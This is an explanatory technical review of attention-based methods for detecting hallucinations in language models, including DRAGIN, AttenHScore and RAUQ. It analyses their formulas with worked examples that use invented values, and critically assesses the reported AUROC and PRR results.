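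The rule averages over the whole answer, so it cannot identify the head until the model has finished, which makes it awkward for real-time use. This seems easy to avoid by choosing the heads in advance. When the researchers fixed one head per layer using 100 validation examples per task, the average PRR of their full method was 0.394, compared with 0.395 when it chose heads separately for each answer.

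The full method also combines attention with generation probabilities. To test the attention term, the researchers replaced the raw weight with versions that compare it with the head's recent or running average, which should detect a sudden drop more directly. Average PRR over 12 datasets fell from 0.413 to between 0.289 and 0.366, so the absolute level of attention was more useful than the change in it, even though the falcon example stands out for its sudden drop.

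### Attention sinks and the algebra that links the measures

Softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head has to place its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models often place it on the first token, which becomes an attention sink. One proposed function of sinks is to stop the model from mixing too much information between tokens.

Binkowski and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest sink was almost always in the prompt, typically at the start marker. Weaker sinks appeared more often in the answer, especially on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tokens involved were mostly special markers, spaces, punctuation and answer formatting. They hypothesise that a hallucinating model shifts from drawing on many parts of its input to a more compressed computation dominated by prior expectations, and that strong sinks are a sign of this shift.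 Their detector, SinkProbe, is a classifier trained on the largest sink scores in each head.

They also argue that several earlier measures depend on sinks. The relationship is exact for a method that Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, had built on graph theory. That method treats tokens as points and attention weights as links between them. It then forms a matrix called the Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $A$ holds the attention weights and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the average attention each token receives. The diagonal entries of $D$ are simply the sink scores. Since $L$ also has only zeros above its diagonal, its eigenvalues are

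$$\lambda_i = s_i - a_{i,i}$$

In every attention table, each eigenvalue equals a token's sink score minus its attention to itself, so the two measures can rank tokens differently. The first token can attend only to itself, so $a_{1,1} = 1$ and its eigenvalue cannot exceed 0. In the example, the start marker has the highest sink score, 0.68, but the lowest eigenvalue, −0.32. The 2025 method keeps only the largest eigenvalues, so it tends to leave out the start marker, a sink that already carries a strong signal according to the 2026 analysis.

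The LLM-Check score is less directly connected to sinks. Each row of attention weights sums to 1, so the more weight a token places on earlier sinks, the less remains for itself, and low self-attention lowers the score. But self-attention doesn't determine how the remaining weight is distributed. In the example, "falcon" places 0.1 of its weight on itself and 0.6 on the start marker. If the 0.9 not placed on itself were divided equally among the four earlier tokens, the start marker's sink score would fall from 0.68 to 0.61, while the LLM-Check score would stay at −1.35.

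The lookback ratio has no algebraic relationship with sink scores, as Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge. A sink in the answer increases the answer's share of attention, which fits the idea that the model is making too little use of the prompt. A sink in the prompt is harder to interpret. In the row for "a", the prompt receives 0.8 of the weight, but 0.5 of that goes to the start marker, which contains no information about the king. The prompt can therefore have a high share of attention even when the model uses little of its content. The 2026 paper defines the ratio as the answer's share, while the original defines it as the prompt's share, so a high value has opposite meanings in the two papers.

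The fourth method they discuss, TOHA, treats $1 - a_{i,j}$ as the distance between two tokens and finds the shortest network connecting the answer to the prompt. A token that receives large attention weights has short links, so it is likely to appear in that network. Again, no equation converts one score into the other. Sinks may well influence all four methods, but the algebra proves a direct correspondence only for the Laplacian eigenvalues.

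The effect of a sink on the model's computation also depends on its value vector. A head's output for token $u$ is

$$O_u = \sum_{i \le u} a_{u,i} V_i$$

where $V_i$ is the value vector of token $i$. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. A weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2, more than three times as much. Sinks such as the start marker tend to have short value vectors, so they can absorb most of a head's attention and barely affect its output.

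Binkowski and colleagues therefore looked for sinks that receive high attention and have long value vectors. In Llama-3.2 3B, on GSM8K and Natural Questions, they compared the length of attention outputs in hallucinated and correct answers. The difference was largest in the middle layers, where their classifier also relied most on sink scores, though the two patterns diverged in some other layers. This suggests that the sinks useful for detection are mainly those with a real influence on the computation, although the classifier receives only attention weights.

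### Concentrated or scattered attention

Attention entropy reappears under another name in work by van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*. The method compares each head's attention with a uniform distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a token that can attend to $T$ positions, this is

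$$D_i = \sum_{j} a_{i,j}\ln\frac{a_{i,j}}{1/T} = \ln T - H_i$$

High divergence means concentrated attention. Divergence equals a term that grows with the length of the text, minus the entropy, so rows with similar entropy can have different divergences. In the example, the rows for "a" and "falcon" have entropies of 1.22 and 1.23 but divergences of 0.17 and 0.38, because "falcon" has one more position to attend to.

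Van Dijk tested instruction-tuned models with 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and labelled their answers to factual questions by matching them against reference answers. A classifier trained to combine the average divergences of all the heads had an AUROC between 0.835 and 0.846 on TriviaQA, so the attention weights contain information about whether an answer is correct.

The direction of the effect is less clear. Wrong answers had more cases of extremely concentrated attention than right ones, and the gap grew towards the top of the distribution. If uncertain models scattered their attention, one would expect the opposite. Van Dijk allows for both patterns: attention may be diffuse when a model lacks knowledge, and concentrated on misleading tokens when it is confidently wrong. That is plausible, but it leaves no simple rule for flagging an answer, since either extreme could indicate an error,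 so the classifier has to learn from labelled examples how to interpret each head.

Van Dijk also concludes that the signal is strongest at factual words, because named entities made up about 73% of the words with the most extreme divergence. This evidence is weak, because named entities made up 67% of all the words analyzed, and the most extreme group was the top 1% of 1,445 words, or only about 15 words.

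This signal does not depend on a few heads, unlike the preceding-token effect. Removing the 50 heads that the classifier relied on most raised its AUROC on TriviaQA slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872, while removing the middle layers lowered it to 0.844. The classifier selected no head on all four datasets or in all three models. These results need not contradict those of Vazhentsev and colleagues, because only a head that normally attends to the preceding token can show a fall in that attention, whereas any head's attention can become more or less concentrated.

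Binkowski and colleagues found that a version of their classifier designed to use few inputs kept only 1% to 4% of the sink scores. The heads whose scores it discarded may also carry the signal, because when several inputs carry the same information, such a classifier tends to keep one and discard the others.

Part of the divergence signal is present before the model writes anything. Van Dijk obtained an AUROC of 0.767 from the prompt tokens alone, compared with 0.871 from the answer tokens. There is no error to detect before the answer begins, so the classifier must be recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues found a similar tendency in token probabilities. A cascade could send such questions to a larger model immediately. However, because the classifier can score well by recognising these questions, a high AUROC is not evidence that it has located a false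 statement from the attention weights.

### Whether attention explains the error

Attention weights show where a head could draw information from, but the value vectors and later layers determine what effect that information has. A drop in attention to the right word therefore does not establish that the drop caused the model's mistake. By the 29th layer, the vector at the position of "a" also contains information gathered from other tokens in earlier layers, so a weight on that position does not measure attention to the word "a" alone.

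Before the current generation of language models, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied recurrent neural networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time, with an added attention layer. They found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation. They also objected that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so substituting artificial weights afterwards is not a fair test. Their own tests suggested that learned weights contain meaningful information about how words relate to predictions.

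A detector can work even if this dispute is unresolved, because the weights only have to predict errors, not cause them. But the reason they predict errors affects how far the detector can be trusted on new material. If attention changes because the model is failing to use the relevant information, the pattern should carry over to other subjects, but it may not if the change merely reflects the kinds of question in a dataset.

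The studies of hallucination have not yet separated these possibilities. Both Binkowski and colleagues and van Dijk describe their findings as correlational. On TriviaQA, van Dijk did rule out answer length, prompt length and the number of digits as simple alternative explanations, since each had an AUROC close to chance or a weak relationship in the reverse direction. A stronger test would be to change the attention and see whether the answers change. Binkowski and colleagues propose disabling particular heads or discouraging attention sinks, then checking whether the model hallucinates less without losing other abilities.

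Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced the attention weights in their score with integrated gradients, which estimate how much each part of a layer contributes to the output by gradually increasing its input from a baseline. Average PRR on seven datasets barely changed, from 0.444 to 0.440. Attention in the selected heads may track real contributions quite well, or considerable changes to the attention term may have little effect on a score that also includes generation probabilities.

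### How much attention detects by itself

LLM-Check offers the clearest test of attention alone, since it uses a fixed formula with no probabilities and no training. Sriramanan and colleagues tested it with Llama-2 7B on FAVA-Annotation, a collection of passages in which people had marked errors, and counted any passage with a marked error as a hallucination. They reported an AUROC of 0.72 for the 21st layer, but results varied considerably between layers. On RAGTruth responses written by the same model, the AUROC was only 0.54.

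Later tests by other researchers have been mostly disappointing. In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues obtained AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.59 on six question-answering datasets, using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues found average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.59 for question answering, summarisation and translation, using four models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. Binkowski and colleagues reported higher AUROCs in 2026, from 0.64 to 0.77. Their result for Llama-3.1 8B on TriviaQA rose from 0.532 in 2025 to 0.678 in 2026. The later paper used less random sampling and a different model to judge the answers, but no experiment isolates the cause of the increase.

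Choosing the tokens and heads more carefully helps. On 12 datasets with Llama-3.1 8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues raised LLM-Check's average PRR from 0.069 to 0.101 by leaving out the prompt tokens, and to 0.144 by also selecting one head per layer. Perplexity, which requires only generation probabilities, still did far better on the same answers, with an average PRR of 0.370.

Attention is more promising as a supplement to generation probability. Vazhentsev and colleagues took a weighted average of each token's generation probability and its attention to the preceding token, without carrying anything over from earlier steps, and obtained an average PRR of 0.388. This was a modest gain over perplexity, but the results varied widely between datasets. On SciQ, a set of science questions, PRR rose from 0.244 to 0.485. On TruthfulQA, where the researchers had first analysed the uncertainty-aware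 heads, it fell from 0.377 to 0.322.

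## AttenHScore: multiplying probability by attention

Vazhentsev and colleagues treat low attention to the preceding token as a sign of error in itself. AttenHScore instead uses attention to decide how much each token's uncertainty should count, on the reasoning that an uncertain word does more damage if the rest of the answer builds on it. An earlier version of this idea appeared in a system that decides when a model should look something up.

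### DRAGIN: attention as a measure of importance

Some systems let a model search for documents while it is writing, so they need a rule for when to search. One of them, FLARE, searches whenever the model gives a token a probability below a threshold. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, argued that the rule should also consider whether the token matters. Their trigger gives each token $i$ the score

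$$S_i = E_i \, m_i \, w_i, \qquad m_i = \max_{j>i} a_{j,i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the token entropy and $m_i$ is the largest attention weight that any later token gives to token $i$ in the model's last layer. The filter $w_i$ is 0 for stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of") and 1 for everything else. The system searches when any token's score passes a threshold, which Su and colleagues set between 0.6 and 1.5 depending on the model and dataset. A token with an entropy of 1.38 and an $m_i$ of 0.6 would score 0.83. With the same entropy and an $m_i$ of 0.1, it would score 0.14.

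Because $m_i$ depends on later tokens, the model has to write past a token before the software can score it. When a token triggers a search, the software cuts the text back to that point and builds a query from the words that the token attended to most. It then adds three Wikipedia passages to the prompt and lets the model continue. In one example, the model was asked how many people the Lewiston Maineiacs' home arena can seat. It named the right arena but gave its capacity as 4,250. That number triggered a search, which found a passage about the arena, and the model changed its answer to the correct 3,677.

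Su and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on four datasets. On 1,000 questions from one of them, 2WikiMultihopQA, which require several linked facts, Llama-2 13B exactly matched the reference answer 30.4% of the time with DRAGIN, compared with 27.0% when it searched after every sentence, 22.4% with FLARE and 18.7% with no search. DRAGIN had the best result in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

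These results depend on the search terms as well as the timing. To isolate timing, Su and colleagues used the last complete sentence as the query for every method and compared the methods on IIRC, a reading-comprehension dataset. Vicuna 13B got 19.6% right with DRAGIN's trigger, 10.3% when it searched after every sentence and 9.7% with FLARE's trigger. Llama-2 13B got 18.7%, 17.1% and 12.8%. DRAGIN's trigger helped both models, but by very different amounts. It differs from FLARE's in its use of entropy, attention and a stopword filter, so this comparison doesn't establish how much of the gain came from attention.

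A trigger can also improve answers without detecting errors well, because extra documents may help wherever the search happens. In *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025), DRAGIN usually led other methods on answer quality but did poorly at identifying which questions the model could answer without help. General-purpose uncertainty scores were consistently among the best at that task.

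Papers on rival systems give examples of DRAGIN's mistakes. In one from *QuCo-RAG* (2025), DRAGIN assigned low uncertainty to "Mario Camerini", which the model had wrongly named as a film's director, and high uncertainty to "II", which the model had copied from the question. *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG* (2025) describes cases in which DRAGIN searched only after the model had written several wrong tokens, and others in which it never searched. These examples were presumably chosen to favour the newer systems, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

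### The formula and a worked example

AttenHScore contains the same quantity $m_i$, although Zhao and colleagues do not cite DRAGIN. They start from a token's negative log-probability, $-\ln p_i$, and multiply it by a weight made of the probability itself and an exponential of the attention:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \, e^{m_i} \ln p_i$$

The sum runs over a window of $K$ tokens. A longer answer has several windows, and its score is the largest $H$ among them. If the score reaches a threshold, the system passes the question to a larger model.

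Suppose a model describing the portrait of Henry VIII writes "a trained falcon" followed by a full stop. With invented probabilities and attention weights, the three words contribute as follows:

| Token | $p_i$ | $-\ln p_i$ | $-p_i \ln p_i$ | $m_i$ | $e^{m_i}$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.06 |
| trained | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.49 |
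| falcon | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.25 |

Together they add 0.80 to the score. "Falcon" is the false word, and it has the lowest probability and receives the most attention, yet it contributes half as much as the harmless adjective before it. In a plain sum of negative log-probabilities, "falcon" would account for 76% of the total.

### What follows from the formula

The odd result for "falcon" comes from multiplying $-\ln p$ by $p$. As the probability falls, $-\ln p$ rises without limit, but $p$ shrinks towards 0. Their product peaks at $p = 1/e$, or about 0.37, where its derivative, $-\ln p - 1$, is 0, and it falls for less likely tokens. Without the attention factor, a token with a probability of 0.05 counts about as much as one with a probability of 0.84, and a token with a probability of 0.01 counts slightly less than one with 0.95.

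How much this matters depends on what $p_i$ stands for. Zhao and colleagues call it "the maximum probability of generating token" $x_i$, which could mean the probability of the most likely token at that step or of the token the model generates. The two differ whenever random sampling picks a token other than the most likely one.

If $p_i$ is the probability of the most likely token, it can be very low only when the model spreads its probability over many alternatives. AttenHScore then underrates the broadest uncertainty because it keeps only one term of the entropy, which sums $-p \ln p$ over every token in the vocabulary. An even split between two tokens and an even split among four give the same value, 0.35, although the second has twice the entropy. An even split among ten gives only 0.23.

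If $p_i$ is the probability of the token the model writes, the formula also gives little weight to an unlikely token picked by chance. Such picks should have been rare in the published tests. Zhao and colleagues sampled from the five most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them. A token with a probability of 0.05 alongside one at 0.90 would then be chosen about three times in a thousand. Unlikely tokens would be chosen more often at a higher temperature.

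One defense of the multiplier is that it stops a single unusual word from dominating the score. Very low probabilities can come from a choice of phrasing, as earlier sections described, and several moderately uncertain tokens may be better evidence of hallucination. This fits Zhao and colleagues' view that hallucination builds up gradually and that the signal from an individual token is often weak. But a wrong name or date may occupy only one or two tokens, and the formula is most likely to underrate these errors.

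An attention weight lies between 0 and 1, so the attention factor $e^{m_i}$ lies between 1 and $e$ (about 2.72). Even with the maximum attention, "falcon" would have contributed only 0.41, less than "trained". The largest possible value of $-p \ln p$ is $1/e$, so no token can contribute more than 1, and a window of $K$ tokens cannot score more than $K$.

The exponential weakens the influence of attention compared with DRAGIN's direct multiplication, although Zhao and colleagues say they use it to amplify that influence. Raising $m_i$ from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies a token's DRAGIN score by eight but only doubles its contribution to AttenHScore. A token that gets almost no attention from later tokens scores near 0 in DRAGIN but keeps its full $-p \ln p$ in AttenHScore. Lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.40 multiplies a token's contribution to AttenHScore by 7.5, so differences in probability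 will usually outweigh differences in attention.

The factor may vary even less in practice. The formula does not specify a head or layer, and Zhao and colleagues say they take a maximum instead of relying on a specific layer or an average, which suggests that they use the largest weight across all heads. In a model with about a thousand heads, at least one may well put nearly all its attention weight on the preceding token. The factor would then be close to $e$ for almost every token, and multiplying all the scores by the same number does not change their ranking or the AUROC.

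AttenHScore's use of attention is also in some tension with the evidence on individual heads. The weight that "falcon" gives to "trained" is one of those considered for the maximum, and a higher value makes the answer look more suspect. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead treat a higher weight of this kind as a sign that the answer is correct, because correct answers had more attention to the preceding token in the heads they selected. Both methods could still work, since AttenHScore uses attention only to magnify existing uncertainty. But if its maximum often comes from those heads, the attention factor could raise the scores of correct answers more than those of wrong ones.

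The more recent *INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) selects attention heads by their function. It studied answers based on retrieved documents and focused on induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier text. It found that these heads help the model answer correctly and lower its entropy, but also appear to activate neurons that raise the entropy again. Entropy can therefore be misleading when a model is correctly copying from a document. The INTRYGUE score adjusts entropy using an estimate of induction head activity. In tests on six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, it matched or beat the strongest alternatives in most settings. This supports combining attention with uncertainty, but it does not show that the largest attention weight from any later token is the right thing to measure.

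### When the score becomes available

As in DRAGIN, $m_i$ is undefined until there is a later token. After that, it rises whenever a new token attends to token $i$ more strongly than any previous one did, and it never falls because it is a maximum over all later tokens so far.

During generation, the running sum of $-p \ln p$ is a lower limit on the window's final score, because later tokens can only add to it. Once the sum includes every token in the window, $e$ times the sum is an upper limit. If the lower limit reaches a fixed threshold, later attention cannot bring the score back below it, so the system can stop the small model at once. If the three words in the example made up a whole window, the limits would be 0.57 and 1.54.

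Zhao and colleagues' published algorithm does not take advantage of this. The small model first finishes its candidate answer. The software then calculates the window scores from by-products of that generation and uses the largest to decide whether to call the larger model, which answers the question from the beginning.

No later token can attend to the last token of an answer, so the weights needed for its factor are missing. The formula does not specify how to handle this. An implementation could set the factor to 1, or run the model once more on the end marker to obtain the weights. The choice matters little in a long answer, but it affects the only token of a one-token answer, and many TriviaQA answers are only a word or two.

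Finally, the formula doesn't carry uncertainty from one token to the next. Zhao and colleagues describe the score as measuring the accumulation and propagation of hallucinations, but accumulation means adding the terms, and propagation enters only through the attention factor. The windows also have fixed boundaries, so a cluster of doubtful tokens can be split between two windows. If $K$ is 10 and tokens 9 to 12 each contribute 0.5, each window gets 1.0 from the cluster, whereas a window containing all four would get 2.0.

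### Detection results

Zhao and colleagues tested the score on Llama-3 8B, Vicuna 7B and Llama-2 13B, using the four question-answering datasets introduced earlier. They labelled the answers automatically, using two rules. The first counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference share in the same order, passes 0.5. The second converts both texts to vectors with a separate language model and requires a similarity of 0.9.

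Both rules can mislabel answers. If the reference is "a dagger" and the model writes "He is holding a dagger in his hand", the two texts share two words in the same order. The usual ROUGE-L formula doubles that count and divides it by the combined length of ten words, which gives 0.4. The true answer counts as a hallucination because it is wordy. AttenHScore is a sum, so it also tends to rise with length, and part of its success under this rule could come from flagging long answers.

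The alternatives included three scores that need only one answer: perplexity, an energy score computed from the logits, and the average gap between the highest and lowest token probabilities. Three others compared ten sampled answers to the same question. The strongest of these overall was EigenScore, which measures how far the answers spread out in the model's internal vector space. The table gives AUROCs under the ROUGE-L rule:

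| Model | Score | CoQA | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | Perplexity | 0.551 | 0.465 | 0.834 | 0.769 |
| | EigenScore | 0.801 | 0.742 | 0.778 | 0.759 |
| | AttenHScore | 0.871 | 0.902 | 0.839 | 0.787 |
| Vicuna 7B | Perplexity | 0.329 | 0.261 | 0.811 | 0.679 |
| | EigenScore | 0.665 | 0.632 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| | AttenHScore | 0.848 | 0.809 | 0.834 | 0.795 |
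| Llama-2 13B | Perplexity | 0.527 | 0.464 | 0.814 | 0.694 |
| | EigenScore | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.750 | 0.765 |
| | AttenHScore | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.822 | 0.779 |

AttenHScore had the highest AUROC in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. On CoQA and SQuAD, where the model answers from a supplied passage, it led the next-best score by 0.07 to 0.18, even though it uses one generated answer instead of ten. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, where answers are shorter, its lead was at most about 0.02.

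Under the similarity rule, AttenHScore still led on CoQA and SQuAD, by between 0.04 and 0.14, but on TriviaQA and Natural Questions it came second or lower with all three models, always by 0.01 or less. With Llama-3 8B on TriviaQA, perplexity reached 0.843 and AttenHScore 0.833. Zhao and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and differences this small should probably count as ties. They fairly describe performance on these simpler questions as comparable to the best existing methods. On TriviaQA, then, AttenHScore's added complexity brings no clear advantage over perplexity. On Natural Questions, it beat perplexity under both rules with Vicuna 7B and Llama-2 13B, by between 0.05 and 0.12, but was roughly level with EigenScore.

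The SQuAD results also contain an inconsistency. In a separate test on Llama-3 8B, Zhao and colleagues varied the strictness of the labelling rules. With the ROUGE-L threshold at 0.5, AttenHScore had an AUROC of 0.862, but the main results give 0.902 for what appears to be the same setting. The values for Perplexity and EigenScore also differ between the two tables under this rule, while the results under the similarity rule match exactly.

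A stricter ROUGE-L threshold in the main experiment might explain the difference. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 and then 0.7 increased AttenHScore's AUROC from 0.837 to 0.862 and 0.873, and lowered perplexity's from 0.553 to 0.508 and 0.494. The main results of 0.902 and 0.465 continue both trends. EigenScore does not fit as well, since its AUROC fell slightly as the threshold rose but is higher in the main results. AttenHScore leads EigenScore by 0.12 even on the lower figures, so the discrepancy does not change the ranking on SQuAD, but it makes 0.902 an uncertain estimate of the score's performance at the stated threshold.

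### Ablations and missing comparisons

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes. Zhao and colleagues used one to compare three ways of calculating the attention term: the maximum, the average, and the attention from the last token alone. The table below gives the ROUGE-L AUROCs. A comparison with the main results shows that the published table has its AUROC and accuracy headings swapped.

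| Attention term | Llama-3 8B, CoQA | Llama-3 8B, SQuAD | Vicuna 7B, CoQA | Vicuna 7B, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.856 | 0.886 | 0.841 | 0.801 |
| Average | 0.867 | 0.898 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Maximum | 0.871 | 0.902 | 0.848 | 0.809 |

The maximum did best every time, but it beat the average by less than 0.005 and the last token by no more than 0.016. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for the maximum because, they say, averaging dilutes important information. The results also suggest that attention has little effect on the score. When a prompt contains a whole passage, each token's attention is divided among many others, so the average weight a token receives is likely to be small. An average of 0.05 would give a factor of 1.05, which would barely change the score.

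The obvious way to check whether attention adds anything to probability is to set the attention factor to 1 for every token and rerun the test. Neither the preprint nor the version published in *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2025 includes this experiment. This is the most important missing result because the method's central claim is that attention does add something.

The papers also don't compare AttenHScore with the plain sum of negative log-probabilities. Unlike perplexity, AttenHScore adds token scores instead of averaging them, multiplies each score by the token's probability, and includes attention. Its large lead over perplexity on SQuAD could come from any of these differences. Summing is a strong candidate because perplexity does worse than guessing on SQuAD, while a score built largely from the same probabilities does very well. A full comparison would start with the plain sum,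 add the probability multiplier, and then add attention, using the same answers and labels each time.

Zhao and colleagues do use a formula without the probability multiplier elsewhere in the same work. To decide which retrieved passages to put first in a prompt, they measure how uncertain the small model is about the question after reading each passage:

$$G = -\sum_i e^{m_i} \ln p_i$$

The sum runs over the tokens of the question, and very improbable tokens dominate it. Applied to "a trained falcon", the formula would give "falcon" 79% of the total, compared with 31% in AttenHScore. Zhao and colleagues do not test $G$ as a hallucination detector, so there is no direct evidence that multiplying by $p$ improves detection.

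AttenHScore changed little on SQuAD when Zhao and colleagues varied the temperature and the number of candidate tokens, whereas methods that compare several answers were more sensitive to temperature. In tests on 2WikiMultihopQA and MultiFieldQA-zh, a Chinese dataset, windows of 10 to 20 tokens worked best. Most TriviaQA answers are shorter than that and fit in one window, so the window length $K$ doesn't affect them. It matters more for full sentences, but Zhao and colleagues do not state which value they used for the four main detection datasets.

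No independent replication of these results appears to have been published. Anyone attempting one would need to decide which probability $p_i$ refers to, which heads supply the attention weights, and how to handle the last token, since each choice could change the score.

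## How token scores accumulate, and the effect of answer length

AttenHScore sums its token scores, while perplexity averages its own. With Vicuna 7B on SQuAD, the two measures ranked the same answers in almost opposite order. This may be partly because summing and averaging treat answer length differently.

### Why a false start spreads

A model's probability for a whole answer of $T$ tokens is the product of the tokens' generation probabilities, $p_1$ to $p_T$:

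$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including any errors, so a token that continues an error can still have a high probability. For example, "Bruce" is likely after "Robert the" even when Robert the Bruce is the wrong answer.

A false start can also cause new errors. Once a model has written that Henry VIII is holding a falcon, it may naturally go on to say that he loved hunting with it, which may also be false. Researchers call this snowballing. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., 2025) suggests that snowballing helps explain why wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. It also suggests that a model adds context to keep a false statement coherent. Both explanations are plausible, but the paper's experiments do not test either.

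Snowballing is awkward for a detector because the amount of false text grows while, as Snel and Oh's results suggest, the token probabilities recover.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, argue that randomness builds up too. They split the variation in a model's internal vector $h_t$ into two parts, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters:

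$$\mathrm{Var}(h_t) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(h_t \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta(\mathbb{E}[h_t \mid \theta])$$

The first part of the uncertainty comes from the random choice of tokens, and the second from uncertainty about the parameters, which the paper treats as the model's lack of knowledge. The paper argues that each sampled token adds to the first part until it hides the second, so a detector should compare several answers. As evidence, it reports that a score based on the layers of a single answer reached an AUROC of only about 0.57 with Llama-2 7B.

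That result does not rule out single-answer detection. The derivation depends on conditions that Wang and colleagues describe as tendencies, and a model that always picks the most probable token has no sampling randomness. Their failed score also used internal vectors. Perplexity also needs only one answer, and it did well on TriviaQA in tests by Zhao and colleagues.

### Five rules applied to one answer

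Suppose a model answers "He is holding a trained falcon on his left hand", with one token per word. The invented probabilities are 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.80, 0.40, 0.10, 0.70, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.99, so "falcon" has the lowest. Each token's score is its negative log-probability. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding ten more tokens about hunting, each with a probability of 0.95.

| Rule | Calculation | 10 tokens | 20 tokens |
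|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Add all the token scores | 4.76 | 5.27 |
| Mean | Divide the sum by the number of tokens | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Maximum | Keep the highest token score | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 80% quantile | Take the score that 80% of tokens do not exceed | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Sliding window | Take the highest mean of three neighbouring tokens | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The mean, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls by almost half even though the answer still contains the falcon. The quantile falls even further. Under both rules, elaborating on an error can make it look safer. The sum rises, but it would rise by the same amount if the extra words were true.

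The maximum and the sliding window don't add up scores over the whole answer. But the maximum depends on a single token, and a longer answer is more likely to contain an unusual but harmless word. If each harmless token independently has a 2% chance of scoring above 2.30, an answer of 10 harmless tokens has an 18% chance of containing at least one score that high, and an answer of 100 has an 87% chance. A sliding window is less sensitive to a single unusual word, but it requires choosing a width.

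The rules also differ during generation. A running sum or maximum never falls, so an answer flagged halfway through is still flagged at the end. A running mean can fall, and in this answer it reaches 0.61 at "falcon" and drops to 0.48 by "hand". With a threshold of 0.5, a system that checks every token would stop the model at "falcon", while one that checks only at the end of the sentence would accept the answer.

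The best way to combine token scores depends partly on where the errors are. Vazhentsev and colleagues distinguish errors spread over a whole text, which they associate with summaries, from errors in a single factual token, which they associate with question answering. Averaging the scores suits the first kind, and taking the maximum suits the second. Their method uses an average, but first changes the scores so that uncertainty about one token carries over to the next.

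### RAUQ step by step

The method is called RAUQ, for Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification. In each layer, it selects the head that pays most attention to preceding tokens, the "uncertainty-aware" head. It then works through the answer and gives each token a confidence $c_i$. The first token's confidence is simply its generation probability. For every later token,

$$c_i = \alpha s_i + (1-\alpha)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

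Here $s_i$ is the token's generation probability and $a_i$ is the selected head's attention weight from token $i$ to the token before it. The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the token's own probability and the confidence carried over from the previous token, and $a_i$ controls how much of that confidence carries over. For base models, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

Suppose an answer contains the four tokens "with a falcon perched", and one layer gives these invented values:

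| Token | $s_i$ | $a_i$ | $0.2\,s_i$ | $0.8\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$ | $c_i$ | $-\ln c_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| with | 0.90 | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| falcon | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| perched | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 1.23 |

"Perched" has a probability of 0.95, but its confidence is only 0.29 because it follows the doubtful word "falcon". If "falcon" had the same probability and attention weight as "a", the confidence of "perched" would be 0.56.

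The layer's score is the average of the last column:

$$u_l = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln c_i$$

This gives 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the same average computed from the probabilities alone. RAUQ repeats the calculation for each layer in the middle third of the model (layers 10 to 22 in Llama-3.1 8B) and keeps the highest result.

The confidence values do not estimate the chance that a token is right. If every token had a probability of 0.95 and an attention weight of 0.7, $c_i$ would settle at 0.43, the solution of $c = 0.19 + 0.56c$. The effect of a low-confidence token on later tokens also fades quickly. At that attention weight, each step keeps 56% of the effect of an earlier change, so about 6% remains after five tokens. Low confidence in "falcon" can lower RAUQ's confidence value for "perched", but in a long description of the bird, the values will return to normal within a sentence.

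For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues change both the constant and the signal. They set $\alpha$ to 0.9, which leaves a weight of only 0.1 for the term containing attention, and replace the probability with

$$s_i = \ln|V| - H_i$$

where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $H_i$ is the token entropy.

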